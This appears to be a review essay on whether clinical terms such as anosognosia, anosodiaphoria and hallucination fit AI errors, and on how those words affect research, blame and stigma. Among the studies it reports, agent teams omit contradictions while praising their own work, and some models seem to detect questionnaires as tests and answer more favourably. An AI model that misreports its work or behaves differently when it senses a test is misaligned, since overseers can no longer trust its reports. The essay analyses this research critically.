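| Model | Score with 16 bits | GPTQ, 8 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits | Worst version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0 | +0.1 | −4.3 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 | −0.2 | −2.8 | −25.5 |
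| Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −43.3 |

None of the models had a notable deficit when quantized to 8 bits with GPTQ. The classifier was trained only on GPTQ versions, so it detected a change in the weights, not an impairment. Some other versions were badly damaged and would be better test cases. Qwen3-32B fell from 69% to about 26% when simple rounding reduced it to 4 bits. One could ask both versions to predict their scores. If both predicted about 69%, the damaged model would have a real deficit and a self-assessment that was accurate only before the damage, which is much closer to anosognosia. Izawa and colleagues did not ask for such predictions.

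"Poor self-report" is a plainer term than "anosognosia". It means only that models give unreliable answers about their own condition, and it fits the mixed results of experiments on introspection. "Anosognosia" would be worth using if it had led to correct predictions that the plainer term had not.

| What anosognosia suggests | Result in quantized models | What one would expect without the term |
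|---|---|---|
| The undamaged system knows its condition | It doesn't | Nothing in ordinary training teaches it |
| Observing one's own performance helps | It doesn't | It can't, if the performance looks normal |
| Some knowledge survives without being reported | A classifier can read the change, but it is unclear whether the model uses it | Different weights produce different activity |
| Awareness of one deficit can coexist with unawareness of another | Untested, since there was only one kind of damage | No clear expectation |

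Surviving knowledge is the most interesting point of comparison. Izawa and colleagues liken the classifier's success, despite the models' failure to report the change, to cases where patients' brains register something the patients don't consciously report. But researchers infer implicit awareness from what patients do or say, while the classifier's success shows only that the information exists. The classifier was also trained on labelled examples of all three versions, whereas the model has no record of its activity before the rounding. Izawa and colleagues suggest training the model to memorise its normal pattern of activity and report departures from it. This is a sensible idea, and it resembles the theory that people compare a movement with a prediction.

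The clinical comparison did lead to one experiment, in which the models saw their own answers, and the negative result was useful. Larger models, or models that can reason before they answer, might do better, but Izawa and colleagues tested neither.

### Seen but not reported

In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) considers the term "anosognosia" for a different failure but chooses "anosodiaphoria", which Babinski also coined and which means a lack of concern about a deficit. McGlynn and Schacter warn against confusing the two conditions, since a patient who is unconcerned about a deficit may still be aware of it. Other clinicians separate them less sharply, and Besharati and colleagues describe indifference as the mild end of anosognosia.

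Fukui, a psychiatrist, studied how teams of AI agents review long documents. He wrote four documents, including a fund prospectus and a software licence, and planted four contradictions in each. In the licence, for example, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration in Singapore, while another sent disputes about termination to a court in Tokyo. Neither clause is wrong by itself, so a reviewer has to compare them to find the contradiction.

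In one condition, a single copy of a model reviewed the whole document. In the other, the team condition, five copies each reviewed certain sections, and their work was combined into one report. No agent was told that the document had been divided. Another model, given a list of the planted contradictions, checked which ones the report identified. Fukui tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. None is among today's leading models. In the team condition, each reviewed 40 documents with contradictions and 24 without. These are some of the results.

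| Model | Contradictions missed alone | Missed by a team | False alarms by a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.6% | 94.4% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, without reasoning | 22.5% | 86.2% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with reasoning | 23.1% | 73.8% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 98.8% | 3.1% |
| Grok-4 | 21.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.6% | 98.1% | 0% |

Every model that could find the contradictions when working alone did far worse as a team of agents. Fukui's explanation is that the two contradictory clauses usually went to different agents. This needs no clinical term, because five people who divided up a contract the same way would have the same difficulty.

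Before publishing the experiment, he discovered that the section names in the agents' assignments came from an earlier project and did not match the documents. He corrected the names for two of the documents and repeated the test with Opus 4.7 without reasoning. The model found 87.5% of the contradictions alone and 15.0% in a team, so the mismatch doesn't explain the drop.

Fukui also separated how well teams detect contradictions from how readily they report them. For detection he used d′, the measure that Ranjan and colleagues applied to reality monitoring. For readiness he used the criterion, c:

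c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of real contradictions that a team reports, and F is its rate of false alarms. A higher c means that the team needs more evidence before it reports a contradiction. From Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7 with reasoning, d′ rose only from 0.59 to 0.66, while c fell from 1.86 to 0.96. The newer model's teams caught more contradictions mostly because they needed less evidence to report one, which also led to more false alarms.

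Fukui attributes this to Anthropic's stronger alignment training and calls it "iatrogenic", the medical word for harm caused by treatment. The evidence for that explanation is thin. He did not measure alignment training, successive models differ in many other ways, and the last step in the series only turned on reasoning.

### Is it indifference?

The case for anosodiaphoria comes from individual transcripts. During each review, Fukui asked the agents for private notes, which he recorded separately from their work. In one review of the software licence by Opus 4.7, an agent noted that the contract was "mutual on the surface and ran one direction underneath", and listed the sections that showed this. The team's report mentioned none of the four contradictions. The agents instead praised the quality of their work and worried about whether they had been fair to an absent colleague called Emma.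 Fukui concludes that the model saw the problem and did not mind it, but adds that "anosodiaphoria" describes the behaviour and not its cause.

The transcript may not show even that much. The agent noticed that the contract favoured one side, which is different from noticing that it contradicts itself. A one-sided contract can be consistent, and sending disputes to both Singapore and Tokyo is a contradiction whichever party it favours. Fukui regards the note as the finding that the contradictions were meant to elicit, but he quotes nothing from it about two clauses contradicting each other.

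Several ordinary explanations are also possible. The agents' notes were kept apart from the report, so they may not have been in view when the team finished its work. The agents had been told to review particular sections, and one that followed this instruction would leave out problems elsewhere. The checking model read only the first 8,000 characters of each report, so it would have missed anything mentioned later. Sycophancy may also have played a part. Fukui rules it out because there was no user to please, but the agents were talking to one another, and their concern for Emma and praise for the collaboration look like a habit of being agreeable.

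It is also impossible to say how common the behaviour is. Fukui had a model look for reports that gave false reassurance, but with three different prompts, only 17% to 50% of the reports it flagged were real cases. Searching for phrases such as "no issues" also failed, because agents often used them about things that were fine. He presents this as a finding about the limits of measurement, but it also means the diagnosis rests on a few selected transcripts.

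Even if an agent did see a contradiction and leave it out, "anosodiaphoria" would be an odd name for it, because the clinical term is about a patient's own disability and the fault here is in a contract. A radiologist who notices a shadow on an X-ray and doesn't mention it has made a serious error, but he doesn't have anosodiaphoria. Researchers had already described something similar without a clinical term, in models that mention a misleading hint in their reasoning but omit it from their answers.

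"Omission" describes Fukui's case better than "poor self-report", since the agent was reporting on a document rather than on itself. "Omission" also leaves the cause open. "Anosodiaphoria" adds the testable claim that the agent would admit the contradiction if asked and still treat it as unimportant. One could give the agent both clauses, ask whether they conflict, and then have it write the report with its answer in view and clear instructions to cover the whole document. If the contradiction now appeared in the report, the earlier omission probably came from how the work was divided. If the agent confirmed the conflict and still approved the contract, indifference would be a much better description.

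## What do the words change for research, responsibility and patients?

Critics say that using clinical terms such as "anosodiaphoria" instead of plain ones such as "omission" steers researchers towards the wrong remedies and tests, excuses the companies that build the models, and adds to the stigma of mental illness. These claims rest mostly on argument, and there is little evidence for them.

### Does the name decide the remedy?

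Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because their training rewarded guessing. If they are right, a model will keep guessing about whatever it hasn't learned until developers change the scoring. Developers who think of these guesses as "confabulation", in the sense of filling gaps in memory, would naturally try to give the model more knowledge instead.

Some researchers do propose remedies that match the term they prefer. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”*, call the errors "AI misinformation". They write that models are only as accurate as the information they receive, and recommend more diverse and representative data. Such data could help a model that has learned a mistake from its training text, but it would do little about the errors over Kalai's birthday, where there was no false information to correct.

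Even in a knowledge-heavy field like medicine, more data may not be enough to prevent AI errors. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a research review, cites a study that linked more than 64% of the errors it identified to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The review cautions that this figure comes from one study and one dataset. If it is roughly right, training on more medical texts would not fix most of those errors.

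Other remedies depend little on which term is used. In *Why we need to be careful with LLMs in medicine*, Bélisle-Pipon (2024) prefers "bullshit" and quotes Hicks and colleagues' warning that "hallucination" suggests solutions that might not work. But he recommends connecting models to a trusted medical database, and de Boer and colleagues, who call such errors confabulations, list a similar remedy.

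Researchers who want to change how models are scored still use the word "hallucination". Kalai and colleagues put "hallucinate" or "hallucinations" in the titles of their papers, and Artificial Analysis gives models a lower "hallucination rate" for abstaining. But the word may have misled other researchers. One could test this by giving engineers the same list of errors under different names and asking which repair they would try first, but no such experiment seems to exist.

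In 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo, who directs a computing centre at Aarhus University, proposed more specific labels, such as "non sequitur" and "hasty generalization". They expect such labels to help researchers understand what produces each error and so make models more reliable, according to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*. A label that identified a cause probably would help, but neither of these fits "03-07", which answers the question asked and doesn't generalise from anything.

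### Psychiatric questionnaires for models

If a model has symptoms, it seems natural to examine it like a patient. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) examined ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini this way. They told each model that it was a therapy client, asked it questions written for human clients, and made reassuring remarks such as "You can fully trust me as your therapist". They then had each model answer more than 20 psychological questionnaires in the same role, and scored the answers by the rules used for people. They also tried to include Claude, but it refused to play the client.

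All three models reached the human cut-offs for several disorders, but their scores depended heavily on whether the researchers asked the questions one at a time or pasted in the whole questionnaire. The table shows some results for worry (scored from 16 to 80) and anxiety (scored from 0 to 21).

| Model | Worry, one question at a time | Worry, whole questionnaire | Anxiety, one question at a time | Anxiety, whole questionnaire |
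|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 80 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, instant | 17 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 27 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 76 | 80 | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 49 | 26 | 7 | 16 |

With extended thinking, ChatGPT went from the highest possible worry score to the lowest. Khadangi and colleagues report that, when given a whole questionnaire, ChatGPT and Grok often identified it by name and gave answers indicating few or no symptoms. Gemini 3.0 Fast's worry score fell while its anxiety score rose, which would be odd in a person.

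A questionnaire's cut-off score is useful only because of research on the people it is meant for. Researchers give the questionnaire to people whom clinicians also interview, and choose the score that best separates those with the disorder from those without it. On the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, designed for women who have recently given birth, a score of 10 or more may indicate depression. ChatGPT scored 15, but that score doesn't predict anything, because no one has compared chatbots' scores with clinical interviews, and it is unclear what an interviewer would look for.

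The answers may not even reflect the content of the questions. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk tests to 56 models. Good personality tests mix statements such as "I worry about things" with reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". Suppose a model answers 4 on a five-point scale to both. Meyer and colleagues would split its answers into two parts, where 3 is the midpoint of the scale:

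trait = 3 + ½ × (4 − 4) = 3

response bias = ½ × (4 + 4) − 3 = 1

The model is neither anxious nor calm. It just prefers high numbers, and a test without reversed statements would have made it look anxious.

Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with the worried statements agreed less with the calm ones, with a correlation of −0.82. Among the models, the correlation was +0.68. The share of the differences due to response bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation, which gives 9% for people and 84% for models. Five models gave the same number to every statement. The bias was weaker but still present in the most capable models.

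However, response bias can't explain ChatGPT's worry score of 80. Five of the questionnaire's 16 statements are reversed, so the model had to reject those five completely and agree completely with the other eleven. It was evidently responding to their content, in the role of a worried client. The low scores on whole questionnaires may have a similar explanation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which models' answers became more socially desirable as they answered more questions, apparently because they detected that they were being tested.

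Some researchers are more optimistic about clinical tests. *MindShift* (2025) calls the MMPI, a long psychiatric questionnaire, valid for language models. Its main evidence is that when prompts gave large models a particular tendency, their scores moved in the expected direction at least 95% of the time. This shows that the test can detect the character a prompt describes. But an actor playing a depressed man could also score as depressed without having depression, so the scores don't show that a model has the condition it was prompted to portray.

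Khadangi and colleagues call the use of human cut-offs "an interpretive metaphor, not a literal diagnosis", and do not claim that models are ill or suffer. But they think "role-play" is too weak a description, and propose "synthetic psychopathology" instead. They point out that Grok and Gemini returned to the same few stories, which described training as a painful childhood. They add that the stories agreed with the questionnaire scores and that each model had its own profile.

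The agreement between the models' stories and their questionnaire scores is weak evidence, because the models answered the questionnaires while still playing the client. The differences between models are more interesting, though they could come from how each company trains its model to talk about itself.

At least one of Gemini's statements to its "therapist", "I would rather be useless than be wrong", can be compared with its behaviour. But Gemini 3 Pro was among the four models that scored below zero when Kalai and colleagues penalised wrong answers.

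Khadangi and colleagues recommend that chatbots used for mental-health support avoid describing themselves in psychiatric terms. This is good advice even if the scores mean nothing, because a lonely or distressed user may believe a chatbot that says it is traumatised.

### Who gets the blame?

People don't usually blame a patient for being ill, and some critics fear that describing AI errors as illness leads people to excuse AI companies in the same way. An essay in The Wire Science argues that chatbot errors are "not pathologies or malfunctions" and that ChatGPT is doing what its designers built it to do when it gives Mars a population of 2.5 billion. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* says that people who treat a program as an agent may shift blame away from its users and programmers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*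 (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which companies blame failures on their AI "agent".

The essay is right that a fabricated answer is a normal product of training. But calling it a malfunction doesn't excuse the company, since people blame the manufacturer when a new car's brakes malfunction. Experiments could test whether "hallucination" sounds more like an illness or a faulty brake, but researchers don't seem to have compared how people react when the same false answer is called a "hallucination" or an "error".

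In the nearest experiment, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) had people read about a picture made with AI. One version of the text described the AI as a tool, and the other as an artist. People who read the artist version held the AI more responsible and the human artist less, but they also gave more responsibility to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. The pattern was the same whether the picture sold at a prestigious auction house or broke copyright law.

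If the same is true of chatbots, describing a model as an agent would move blame from the lawyer or doctor who relied on it to the company that built it. This only partly matches the critics' fear, because they expect the company to escape blame too. But the two versions differed in much more than one word, and neither used a clinical term.

People also blame AI systems even when a description contains no illness words. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. They gave the system an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. The story included no developer to blame instead.

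In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where the blame people place on an AI system goes when the law does not allow it. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company running the AI and the AI system, and 36% assigned some to the system. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again.

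Much of the system's share of the blame went to the victim or the user. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the system, depending on how the researchers counted. The shift can cost victims money. Suppose a victim has lost $100,000 and a juror puts 10% of the fault on her and 30% on the system. If a third of the system's share moves to her, her fault rises to 20%. Under a rule that reduces compensation in proportion to the victim's fault, she would receive $80,000 instead of $90,000.

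A word that made jurors blame the system more could therefore hurt victims, but Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the wording. Other studies also leave the effect of a clinical word unclear. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), people who watched a video presenting models as companions credited them with greater mental capacities than other participants did. Videos presenting models as machines or tools affected people's attitudes, but not their beliefs about these capacities. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), participants blamed the user in about 12% of comments on a factual error and 4% of comments on a hallucination. The two errors were different, so the label may not explain the difference in blame.

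Critics of the word "hallucination" disagree about how it affects trust. Bélisle-Pipon says that it trivialises a serious problem, but the passage he quotes from Hicks and colleagues warns that it could cause "unnecessary consternation among the general public".

### Does the word harm patients?

Østergaard and Nielbo called "hallucination" imprecise and potentially stigmatising. The psychiatrist Joseph Thornton made a similar criticism in a letter to JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2023. AuntMinnie quotes him as saying that "confabulation" would avoid "further stigmatization of both AI and persons who experience hallucinations". Teva Brender, the doctor whose article Thornton was answering, agreed that people should stop using "hallucination" but objected that "confabulation" makes a chatbot seem alive, because the word's definition mentions intent. About three weeks later, Thornton and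 two colleagues dropped "confabulation" in favour of "AI misinformation".

Hatem and colleagues repeat the claim that "hallucination" is a stigmatising term but offer no data for it. They also repeat the worry that it stigmatises AI systems, which is hard to take seriously, but the worry about people is more plausible. Cherney and Malhi, in *Stigma and the pejorative use of disabling conditions*, argue that using a condition as a metaphor for something undesirable stigmatises the people who have it. "Hallucination" has become a common word for what makes chatbots untrustworthy, and people with schizophrenia already have reason to fear that others won't believe them.

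However, saying that a chatbot hallucinates is not an insult aimed at a person. *Beware the Word Police*, an article in a psychiatric journal, accepts that words such as "schizo" worsen stigma, but warns that scolding people for their language has unintended consequences.

"Confabulation" doesn't clearly avoid stigmatizing patients. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* recommends it partly to spare people who hallucinate, but lists harmful alcohol use and neurocognitive disorders among the causes of confabulation. People with Korsakoff's syndrome or dementia also face stigma, and fewer of them are able to object. The word may do less harm now because fewer people know it, but that advantage would disappear if everyone adopted it.

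Replacing one clinical word with another can also fail to reduce stigma. British clinicians often use "psychosis" instead of "schizophrenia". *Using Twitter to compare attitudes towards schizophrenia and psychosis* examined 423 tweets and found stigmatising attitudes in 70.9% of those containing "psychosis" or "psychotic", significantly more than in those containing "schizophrenia" or "schizophrenic".

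There seems to be no survey of what patients think of the term "AI hallucination". The nearest evidence is a survey, reported by Broadview, in which 71.4% of respondents found the name "schizophrenia" stigmatising. Raquelle Mesholam-Gately, a psychologist who helped lead the survey, told WBUR (2022) that the stigma around the term may keep people from seeking care. But a diagnosis describes a particular person, so these findings may not apply to a word for software errors.

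Clinicians have continued to speak on patients' behalf. For World Schizophrenia Awareness Day in May 2026, the AI division of the Psychological Society of South Africa published *When AI Meets Schizophrenia*. It calls the shared word *hallucination* "more than a quirk of language" and says that AI does not experience hallucinations but "produces errors". It uses the word mainly to start a conversation, and its much greater concern is chatbots that agree with users' delusions.

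Patients also face discrimination that has nothing to do with chatbots. Schizophrenia & Psychosis Action Alliance's *Discrimination and Stigma* (2024) points out that Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people, limits inpatient care in psychiatric hospitals to 190 days in a lifetime but sets no such limit for other specialties. Any harm from the term "AI hallucination" is probably small by comparison. But changing a word is much easier than changing an insurance scheme, and if many patients said the word hurt them, that would be a good reason to change it.

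### The case for keeping the familiar word

The best practical argument for "hallucination" is that people already know the word. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* notes that the Cambridge Dictionary named it word of the year. A doctor can briefly warn a patient that chatbots hallucinate, but many patients would have to ask what "confabulate" means.

Not everyone has received the warning, though. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 31% of participants reported a significant loss of trust in language models after experiencing hallucinations. Some seem to have learned of the problem from the survey itself. One participant, whom the familiar word had not warned, wrote after reading an example that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

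Plain language can work as well. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. In Northeastern Global News' *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they 'hallucinate'?*, the researcher Fayyad suggests just saying that "the model made an error".

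"Error" is a vague warning, because it could mean a misspelling or a slip in arithmetic. It doesn't prepare people for a detailed reference to an article that nobody wrote. "The chatbot makes things up" conveys that risk without medical vocabulary, but nobody seems to have tested whether it warns people as well as "hallucinates" does.

Replacing an established term also makes it harder for researchers to find one another's work. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* describes definitions of "hallucination" as inconsistent and sometimes contradictory, but keeps the word. There is some reason to keep it in medical imaging, because a program that adds detail the scanner never recorded does much the same thing as Baker and Kanade's face program.

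Switching to "confabulation" would cause these problems without giving researchers a settled meaning, because Farquhar, Kim and Marín define it in incompatible ways. Researchers would cause fewer problems by keeping "hallucination" and stating in each paper exactly which errors they count.
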